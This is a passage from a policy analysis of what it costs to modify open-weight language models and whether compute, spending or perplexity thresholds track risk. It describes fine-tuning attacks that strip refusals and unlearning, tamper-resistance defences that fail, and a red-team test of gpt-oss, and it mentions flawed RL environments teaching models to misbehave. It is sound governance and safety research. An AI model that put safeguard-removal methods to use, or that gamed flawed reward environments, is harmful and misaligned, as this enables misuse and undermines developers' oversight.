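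Distillation also avoids most of the cost of developing an ability from scratch. With the extra thinking time, s1 scored 56.7% on AIME, close to its Gemini teacher's 60.0%. Sky-T1 scored 43.3%, compared with 50.0% for its teacher, QwQ. Alderete and colleagues describe a 2023 result in which a 770-million-parameter model trained on a larger model's explanations outperformed Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM.

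In their own experiment, Alderete and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model write a one-sentence reason for each training example. Learning to give these reasons made their LoRA-tuned model four points more accurate, while filler sentences of the same length did not help. On prompts like those in the training data, their small models beat the 8-billion-parameter model, which had no special training for the task. But they did much worse on harmless prompts that looked alarming, flagging 27% to 66% of them as unsafe, compared with 2% to 3% for the larger model.

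### Cheaper chips, better methods or stronger base models?

Modifications could become cheaper because chips cost less to rent, because methods improve, or because newer base models need less tuning. Rents explain little of the recent fall. Alpaca's 24 A100-hours cost up to $100 in 2023 and would cost about $45 at Chung and Du's average price for November 2026, but H100 rents have been rising. NovaSky's $450 run works out at $2.96 per H100-hour from the cloud company Lambda in January 2025. Chung and Du found Lambda charging $3.79 or $4.89 in November 2026, depending on the version of the chip, so the same run would cost $576 or $743.

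Better methods have clearly lowered the cost. Sky-T1 and s1 started from the same model and used the same kind of chip, but s1 took seven GPU-hours to train, compared with 152 for Sky-T1 (though s1's stronger teacher may explain part of the difference). In reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues reused the base model and data of an earlier project, DeepScaleR, which reported spending about $4,500. They trained an adapter in a short run, spent $94 including tests, and averaged 48.4% over six benchmarks, compared with DeepScaleR's 48.7%. However, they chose their best checkpoint using those same benchmarks, which inflates their score.

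Chung and Du compared the costs of seven models that different teams had tuned from the same base, so stronger base models can't explain the differences. They used November 2026 rents wherever a team had not published its own total, so changes in rents can explain little. Their own model cost $4.71 and the other six cost between $54 and $1,077, with similar average accuracy. They used a method found by an autonomous AI agent, whose experiments they reproduced and extended. The method compresses the information that the optimizer uses to update the weights and stores the weights more compactly. This reduces the main memory needs of a 7-billion-parameter model from 113 GiB to 18 GiB, so the job fits on one RTX 5090, which rents for about $0.65 an hour.

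They also measured the cost of 100 training steps with their program and with others, such as the public program TRL:

| Training program | On an H100 | On RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | $12.94 | $15.67 |
| PocketRL | $4.99 | $1.40 |

Moving to the cheaper cards raises the cost with TRL, because the job needs two of them and takes much longer, but cuts it by 72% with PocketRL. Changing both hardware and method lowers the cost about ninefold, from $12.94 to $1.40. That saving can't be divided neatly between the two, because the cheaper card saves money only when used with PocketRL.

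Stronger base models probably have a large effect, but it is even harder to isolate. NovaSky got only modest gains from models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their tuning only activated a reasoning ability the model had acquired in pretraining. Chung and Du's newer base model, Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 47.9% on six mathematics tests before any tuning, while their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.0% after tuning, but the newer model is also nearly four times as large. Separating the three causes would require applying one method to base models from successive years at fixed chip prices, which none of these projects did.

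Whether the price is still falling depends on the method. Chung and Du's comparison shows that reinforcement learning is getting much cheaper. But the chip cost of bringing a model of about 30 billion parameters to around 50% on AIME has hardly changed. It was about $21 in January 2025 and $23.53 in November 2026, although the later method needs no teacher. Further savings on chips would matter little at this level, because data, failed runs and staff already cost more.

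### Compute-equivalent gain

A dollar price doesn't show how much an improvement is worth, and scores on different tests are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Suppose that a developer trains a model with compute C and then raises its score with some enhancement. If the same kind of model would need training compute C′ to reach that score without the enhancement, then

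compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One of their examples uses OpenAI's GPT-3 models on school-level word problems. Researchers trained a second copy of the model, called a verifier, to judge whether a solution was correct. The model then wrote 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one the verifier rated highest. With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold. The verifier learned from 7,500 problems with 100 solutions each, at about 200 tokens per solution, or 150 million tokens in total. Pretraining had used 300 billion tokens, so training the verifier took 0.05% as much compute.

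| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost, as a share of the original compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a web browser | over 13 on a question-answering test | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Submitting the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
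| Learning from a teacher model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | unchanged |
| Prompting the model to think step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times higher |

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. The training typically took less than 1% of the original compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. But 1% can still be a large sum. For the example model it is about $129,000, enough to pay for 15,000 of the $8.60 runs. Some of the enhancements, such as prompting, leave the weights unchanged, so a rule on modified weights would not cover them.

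Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate. They ran no experiments of their own and relied on published results, and researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique does best. The measure is also unreliable on tests where larger models score barely higher than smaller ones. On one mathematics test, fitting a line to the scores of models that had learned from scientific papers and answered by majority vote gave a gain of 1.2 million, which Davidson and colleagues considered implausible. Many gains are also narrow. A model that learns to use a calculator, for example, improves only at arithmetic. Finally, the cost estimates leave out labour. A better way of training verifiers took about 0.001% of the original compute, but it required people to judge 800,000 steps of reasoning, which would take over 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

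### Rising budgets for post-training

The 1% figure applies to models from 2023 and earlier. Davidson and colleagues estimated that OpenAI used 0.31% of GPT-3's training compute to turn it into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Heim and Koessler estimated around 1% for typical fine-tuning in 2024. DeepSeek's $294,000 for R1 is about 5% of its figure for V3, but that share is in dollars, so it is only roughly comparable with the others, which are in compute. The largest American laboratories rarely publish such figures, but Chung and Du describe reinforcement learning with checkable answers as a major expense in training frontier models.

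Reinforcement learning is expensive largely because the model has to generate its own practice answers, one token at a time. For the two models in *CantoneseLLM v2*, it took five times as many GPU-hours as all the other tuning stages combined, not counting failed attempts. For the larger model, generating answers took up 87% of each training step. The average answer was about 3,700 tokens long, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384 and delayed the rest. Each training step becomes more expensive as models learn to reason at greater length.

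Leading laboratories' budgets can rise while prices fall for those who follow. A laboratory pays heavily to develop an ability first, and others then copy it through distillation or start from the published weights. By September 2025, users had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, 10.9 million times.

A rule set at the proposed ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on post-training might cover the laboratory that first develops an ability, but it would not cover the people who copy it. If DeepSeek paid $2 per chip-hour, R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours. That is 2 × 10^23 FLOP, around the ceiling, if the chips ran at the speed assumed for the example model. They probably ran slower, since writing answers uses chips inefficiently. At the same assumed speed, s1 took about 10^19 FLOP, or one ten-thousandth of the ceiling.

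## What does it cost to undo a model's safeguards, and can developers raise that cost?

A language model learns from trillions of words, and some of what it learns could help someone do harm. Developers usually deal with this in post-training by rewarding the model for refusing dangerous requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights. Someone modifying the model to get at that knowledge only has to change how the model responds. If the developer instead keeps dangerous material out of the pretraining data, the modifier has to find it and teach it to the model, which takes far more data and computing.

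In published studies, researchers have repeatedly removed refusals from open-weight models at very little cost. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have also tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Some researchers have tried to remove knowledge from a finished model, a procedure called unlearning. According to Casper and colleagues, a few dozen steps of fine-tuning have consistently undone both refusal training and unlearning. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after each batch of examples.) *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an explanation from earlier work that fine-tuning tends to put a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more tuning revives the abilities underneath.

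### Damage that nobody intended

People who fine-tune a model can also weaken its safeguards by accident, as Xiangyu Qi and co-authors reported in 2023. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported consistent results in *TamperBench*, where they scored models from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.35 after tuning on harmless data and 0.85 after deliberate tampering.

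Some defences are just as fragile. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that harmful topics disrupt its internal processing. Tuning the model on Wikipedia articles quickly made this defence ineffective, while models that had never learned the dangerous material still lacked that knowledge after the same tuning. The health company in the earlier example, which taught a model medicine in neglected languages, could therefore weaken the model's safeguards without noticing or spending anything extra.

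### Training a model to resist tampering

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make them harder to remove. Researchers usually report a defence's strength as the number of fine-tuning steps or the amount of text it withstands.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one of the best-known defences, called TAR. TAR first scrambles the model's internal handling of hazardous topics. It then simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack fails. The paper tested TAR against 28 variants of attack, with up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, and concluded that progress on tamper resistance was tractable.

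Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of those tests with the original code, running each five times with different randomness. The defended model initially scored about 25% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, the score expected from guessing. In the most successful attack from each test, tampering raised its score above 60%, close to that of the undefended model. The original paper's results fell within the range of the new ones, so they were not misreported. But an attacker can run the same procedure five times and keep the best result. A second defence, RepNoise, failed in the same way.

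TAR also made the model much worse at harmless tasks. Qi and colleagues found that the latest version scored 4.8% on school-level word problems, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model, and often answered ordinary biology questions with nonsense.

Other re-tests have had similar results. Developers of defences often report that they resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues put the best result confirmed by independent testers at several hundred steps. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) also proves that an attacker who adapts to the defence can efficiently undo any method that works by slowing fine-tuning.

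In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues systematically tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences, and searched 40 settings for each combination. They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that answers every request but knows little is not much use to an attacker. All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before tampering, the defended model scored only 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 without the defence.

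The defences did better against a weakened attack. On one Qwen model, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers tuned its settings. That might be enough to stop careless or half-hearted attempts, but it offers little protection if one skilled team breaks the defence and publishes the result. *TamperBench* measures how harmful a model becomes rather than what the tampering costs, so its scores can't be converted into a minimum cost.

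### Leaving the knowledge out

The defence with the best results so far is to filter dangerous material out of the data before training. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and others on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. A program first searched every document for terms on a list and kept documents with fewer than two of the terms, which made up over 90% of the total. The strictest version of the filter removed all the rest. In a milder version, a small language model read the flagged documents meant for the last part of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

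The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests, but on the stricter of two tests of threat-related biology they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the post-training defences withstood.

The models were small, had no chat training and were tested only with multiple-choice questions on a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a relevant abstract, the model could answer questions about it, though they note that someone who can find the document could also read it. Adding circuit breaking stopped the model from using the abstract, but no combination of defences worked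 when testers both supplied the abstract and tuned the model.

Filtering training data seems to work for facts but not for tendencies. Models trained without toxic text are not reliably harder to make toxic, perhaps because rudeness takes no specialised knowledge, whereas a technical fact may appear in only a few documents. Filtering is harder still for cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. Partial filtering may also achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets when it trained its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found no clear effect on the model's biology scores.

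Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, which removes a dangerous phrase but keeps the harmless text around it. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They stated the result as the reverse of a compute-equivalent gain. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

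The factor of 7,000 measures how little the model learned, and restoring the knowledge was much easier than that suggests. To bring models back to normal on medical text, Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as much tuning data after token filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. That 1.5-fold advantage is well below the tenfold advantage O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering, though the two teams covered different subjects, compared filtering with different defences, and measured recovery differently.

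### Ten thousand steps in dollars

By the usual formula, tuning a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens takes 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/1,800 of its pretraining compute. O'Brien and colleagues' runs took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates the cost at about $200. At the H100 rent used earlier, 34 chip-hours would cost $100, and an efficient run could cost less. Tuning the 70-billion-parameter example model on the same amount of text would cost about $260 and use 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. The proposed ceiling on post-training, 10^23 FLOP, is nearly 800 times that.

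O'Brien and colleagues concede that this "is not a very large amount". Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands more for little extra. They place more hope in the cost of data. The texts they used came from a set of data and tests on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that cost over $200,000 to make. They therefore suggest that a modifier might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, with considerable expert help, to assemble good material. If so, the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the computing. That barrier would last only until someone published a suitable collection, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a bottleneck the data would be.

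No defence can make tampering cost more than training an equivalent model from scratch, because an attacker would then train one instead. The forum post uses this ceiling to estimate how long any defence could last. It takes two estimates from the research group Epoch AI: hardware performance per dollar grows 1.4-fold each year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Together these lower the cost of a given result about 74-fold in three years, while hardware alone lowers it by a factor of 2.7. To keep the cost of tampering above $10,000 for three years, a defence would have to cost about $700,000 to break today if both trends continue, or $27,000 if only hardware improves.

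At the chip speed and rent assumed earlier, pretraining O'Brien and colleagues' model would cost about $47,000. Three years later, even a perfect defence on it would be worth only $17,000 at the slower rate of decline and about $630 at the faster one. A perfect defence on the example model, which would cost $12.9 million to pretrain, would still be worth about $174,000 after three years at the faster rate. These rates are rough, and chip rents have recently risen, but the figures suggest that developers would gain most by protecting large models.

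It therefore matters whether defences get stronger as models grow, but there is little evidence on this. Rathi and Radford found that the tuning needed to recover filtered knowledge takes a smaller share of pretraining compute in larger models, and that this share falls faster for unlearning than for filtering. Pretraining compute rises steeply with model size, so the absolute amount of compute needed could still increase. Their largest model was about a fortieth the size of the example model.

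### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tested what a well-funded adversary could turn the model into. They assumed the adversary had skilled engineers, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. Acting as this adversary, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system to remove the model's refusals, and then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

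They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" risk. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the two were about level. Cybersecurity tuning hardly helped. The model failed every simulated network attack unless it had hints, mostly because it managed its time badly and struggled with its tools. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the tuned model did not reach High in either field, and the company published the weights.

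Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and found that on most biology tests at least one of them already scored about as well. They warned against relying on that comparison alone, because a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could still reach a dangerous level.

Few developers have followed the example. When Casper and colleagues wrote, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. Tse and colleagues argue that these worst-case tests should be a necessary step before any open-weight release. The tests are becoming more urgent because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. OpenAI treated one closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025, and a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than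 a year behind the leading closed ones. If that lag held, open-weight models of similar ability would have arrived by mid-2026. According to IISD's summary, *expert report identifies AI risks recommends solutions*, the 2026 edition describes technical safeguards as improving but significantly limited, and misuse of open-weight models as particularly hard to prevent and trace.

### Why the true minimum may be lower

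Whatever researchers spend on making a model dangerous is only an upper bound on the minimum cost, because the cheapest way of all might not be among those they tried:

lowest cost over all possible methods ≤ lowest cost over the methods tried

We learn less from a test that the model withstands. If one method has not worked after $200 of computing, that method costs more than $200, but an untried one might cost $50. Testing can therefore lower the known upper bound on the minimum cost, but it can't prove a lower bound. OpenAI's assessment is good evidence that raising gpt-oss to High was hard in 2025, but it doesn't prove that doing so would have cost over a million dollars. Wallace and colleagues listed several changes that might have worked better, including larger and more varied training data, more elaborate tools, and further pretraining on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered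 out.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that simple attacks defeat defences built to withstand fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that testing only against fine-tuning is incomplete, because people who run a model themselves have much cheaper options than fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims as safe makers do. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. A developer could similarly state which methods a model had withstood, and up to what budget. The rating would also need a date. Chung and Du published their much cheaper reinforcement learning method 15 months after OpenAI's assessment, so a modifier with the same budget can now afford many more attempts.

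## Does modification cost predict risk better than training compute?

Regulators can't test every model in depth, so they need a simpler measure to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Training compute is the usual choice. Modification spending and the minimum cost of a harmful modification are alternatives. A good measure separates dangerous models from harmless ones, and is one that developers can't easily change without changing the danger.

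Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, faced a similar problem in deciding which of a company's uses of compute count as improving its AI. They wanted a definition that companies could not escape by relabelling their work, and that experts could apply without much disagreement. They also preferred including some harmless work to leaving out work that mattered. That preference makes sense for a rule that leads only to paperwork and tests, because a false alarm then takes some of a developer's time, while a dangerous model that the rule misses may get no scrutiny. False alarms do much more harm if the rule bans something.

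### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

Heim and Koessler defend training compute with a chain of correlations. Scaling laws, measured across many models, describe how prediction errors shrink as pretraining compute grows. Models that predict better also tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm, partly because people can misuse them for more purposes and rely on them more. Training compute is also fairly hard to game, since a developer who cuts it and changes nothing else gets a weaker model.

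Heim and Koessler accept that these correlations are loose. Some models with high training compute pose little danger, and some with low training compute could pose a lot. They also accept that capability tests and effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better methods, would track risk better. But capabilities and effective compute are much harder to measure than training compute, and a first filter has to work early and cheaply.

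Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, disputed the correlations in a 2024 essay. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which summarises the case for policymakers, lists other things that determine capability, such as data quality, the model's design and later tuning. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a system to recognise cats, and a year later a team did the same with two cores and four GPUs. Risk also depends on the contents of the training data, the safety work and the setting in which people use the model, none of which a FLOP count includes. Cohere contrasts compute with birth weight, which doctors can use as a threshold because its link to harm is clear and well evidenced.

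Cohere also points out that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 outperforms Falcon, which has 180 billion parameters. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares the models' sizes and not their training compute, and a small model can take a lot of compute to train. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, as much as training a 180-billion-parameter model on about 670 billion tokens.

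Hooker concluded that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay raised relevant challenges but misjudged what thresholds are for. Under the European law and Biden's order, developers whose models crossed the threshold mostly had to notify the government, test the models and secure them. Heim and Koessler's reply deals well with harmless models above the threshold, since tests can clear them, but is much weaker on dangerous models below it, which nobody has to test.

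### Compute and capability since 2024

Recent figures suggest that very capable models can now fall below the higher threshold. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on a disclosure by the company. That count includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the post noted that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10^26 FLOP. California's threshold would therefore miss some frontier models even though it counts fine-tuning. Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP may still cover them.

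A lower threshold also has drawbacks. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 that a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden smaller developers. He put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP. If that is right, models at or near the frontier differ more than tenfold in training compute.

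Much recent progress also seems to have come from work done after pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began growing almost twice as fast around April 2024. The speedup roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, though the timing alone doesn't prove that they caused it. Compute still matters a great deal, and Anthropic said in the same disclosure that it may remain the most important resource in AI research.

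### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested tracking how well a pretrained model predicts text, whatever compute went into it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a common yardstick for AI developers. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the measure depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

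loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematics problems. If the losses use natural logarithms, these are perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

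Perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute. When a better training method produces a stronger base model from the same compute, perplexity improves and the FLOP count stays the same. But neither of them tracks what post-training adds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz infers that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Pretraining then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. (Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss partly explains the shape of its curve.)

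Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One is that loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that o3 has roughly the same loss as GPT-4o and scores 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

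Kaplan also objected that companies could evade a limit while giving up almost nothing, by training in a way that worsens a model's loss without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but subtler ones may be hard to tell from legitimate changes in training.

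Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path." This training uses environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring, and flawed scoring can teach a model to misbehave. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

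No company has worked under such a limit, so Kaplan's objection is a prediction. There is some evidence about how much progress would continue. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted this equation to their scores on Epoch AI's index:

score = a + b × log-perplexity of the base model + c × release date

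Scores rose by 6.9 points a year (the value of c) among models whose base models were equally good at prediction. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The first rate is 52% of the second, so about half of the progress would have continued with perplexity held fixed. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models, or for companies that put all their effort into post-training because of a limit. The share could well be higher for those companies.

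Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone could plausibly turn existing base models into superhuman AI researchers. They still favour a perplexity limit as part of a broader scheme, because slowing some progress is better than slowing none. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods during the slowdown and apply them all at once when it ended.

Kaplan's prediction applies equally to a compute threshold that counts only pretraining, the kind Heim and Koessler recommend. Such a threshold does not limit how much reinforcement learning a developer does. Testing finished models would close this gap, and Kaplan wants laboratories to track their models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving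 rapidly*, from the evaluation group METR, that testing is getting harder as models improve.

### Five test cases

The gains in OpenAI's figures came from a developer modifying its own models, but outsiders also modify models, usually on much smaller budgets, and a useful measure has to work for them too. Five hypothetical cases show where each measure goes wrong. The frontier model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and the small model took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. "Great expense" means $1 million of chip time, or about 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP at the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier. The training threshold is Europe's 10^25 FLOP, and the spending threshold is the proposed ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. The minimum-cost rule covers any model that someone could make dangerous in a specified way for less than $10,000.

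| Case | What a rule should do | Training compute | Modification spending | Minimum cost of a harmful modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier open-weight model with its safeguards removed for under $100 | Cover it | Covers it | Misses it | Covers the original before anyone tampers with it |
| A small model tuned at great expense in a hazardous field | Cover it | Misses it | Covers it | Misses the original, and covers the tuned model if someone tests it |
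| A frontier model tuned at great expense for customer service | Add no duties for the tuning | Adds none, but already covers the original | Adds duties | Adds none, unless the tuning weakens safeguards |
| A model quantized to run on a laptop | Treat it like the original | Treats it like the original | Misses it | Treats it like the original |
| A small model distilled from a strong one | Cover it if it has a dangerous ability | Misses it | Misses it | Covers it if someone tests it |

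Modification spending does worst here, but some of its results depend on how the threshold is set. The $1 million spent adapting the frontier model for customer service is about 1% of the cost of that model's training compute, so a threshold of one third of the original compute, like Europe's, would not cover the project. It would still cover the small model tuned in a hazardous field, because the same $1 million is 68% of the cost of that model's training compute.

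But it would miss that model if most of the money went to experts and data. For O'Brien and colleagues' task, the data might cost hundreds of times as much as the compute. A group could spend $1 million in those proportions and stay far below any proposed FLOP threshold.

Training compute still helps predict the risk of the frontier model whose safeguards someone removed. That model can do harm mainly because of what it learned in pretraining, which its training compute reflects even though the tampering adds almost nothing to the total. Training compute understates the risk of the distilled model, which takes on its teacher's abilities, because the total includes none of the compute that trained the teacher. European law does count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, as Heim and Koessler point out, but generating the teacher's answers takes a tiny amount of compute compared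 with training the teacher.

Quantization barely changes the minimum cost of modifying a model. Anyone who downloads the original can quantize it, so a competent assessor will already have allowed for that. But more people can run the smaller copy, and they can do so without renting chips from a company that might notice.

The minimum-cost measure avoids outright mistakes about the finished models only if someone tests them. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss assumed a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Nobody can run a test like that on every tuned or distilled model, so a cheaper measure has to determine which ones to test. Training compute can select the frontier model for testing, but neither it nor spending would select the distilled one.

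### The argument from cheapness

These results point to a more general argument for watching the minimum cost instead of the spending:

1. A spending threshold covers a harmful modification only if the modifier spends more than the threshold.
2. People who want to make a harmful modification can usually do it for close to the lowest known cost.
3. That cost tends to fall, because methods and data stay available once someone has published them.
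4. A fixed threshold therefore covers fewer harmful modifications over time.
5. When the cost is very low, the original model's safeguards do little to limit what people can do with it.
6. The danger then depends mostly on what the original model could do without safeguards, and hardly at all on what any modifier spent.

Suppose ten groups make harmful modifications. The smallest modification uses 10^19 FLOP, and each of the others uses about three times as much as the one before, up to 3 × 10^23. A threshold of 10^22 FLOP covers the largest three. If a better method cuts everyone's compute by a factor of ten, the threshold covers only one, and after another tenfold cut it covers none, even though the ten modified models are as dangerous as before.

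If a regulator lowered the threshold each time, ordinary tuning would soon exceed it. Tuning the 70-billion-parameter example model on ten million tokens takes 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP whether the training data is about chemical weapons or tax returns. A threshold low enough to cover tampering that takes little compute would therefore also cover many small businesses and students.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the cost of modification keeps falling. The claim is well supported for removing refusals, which has been cheap for years. It is less certain for teaching a model something it never learned, because good data may be expensive and hard to find. Chip rents have also risen recently, so any fall in cost must come mostly from better methods. If adding new dangerous knowledge stays expensive, a spending threshold remains somewhat useful for that kind of modification, provided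 the expense is for computing.

Not everyone looks for the cheapest method. A state weapons programme might spend heavily to get the best result, but it would be very unlikely to report that spending to a regulator. The people most likely to be careless with money, such as companies with large budgets, are mostly not trying to do harm.

The argument's claim about low minimum costs has a different problem. If removing refusals is cheap for every open-weight model, the cost of doing so doesn't distinguish one model from another. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, all 21 models became harmful after tampering, including weak ones that would be little use to an attacker. The minimum cost is informative only when it is the cost of reaching a specific ability, such as giving a novice meaningful help with a known biological threat. A weak model might need years of research to reach that level, while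 a strong one might need a few dollars of tuning. Because this cost depends on both capability and safeguards, it can predict risk better than spending can, but it is also much harder to estimate.

### Does high spending still mean high capability?

Defenders of a spending threshold can reply that large modifications produce real gains, regardless of what small ones do. Frontier models provide good evidence for this. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how companies produced o1, o3 and GPT-5 by applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to existing pretrained models. GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart on Anthropic's index, despite having almost the same pretraining loss. Knowing that a company was spending heavily on reinforcement learning would therefore have given a regulator important information.

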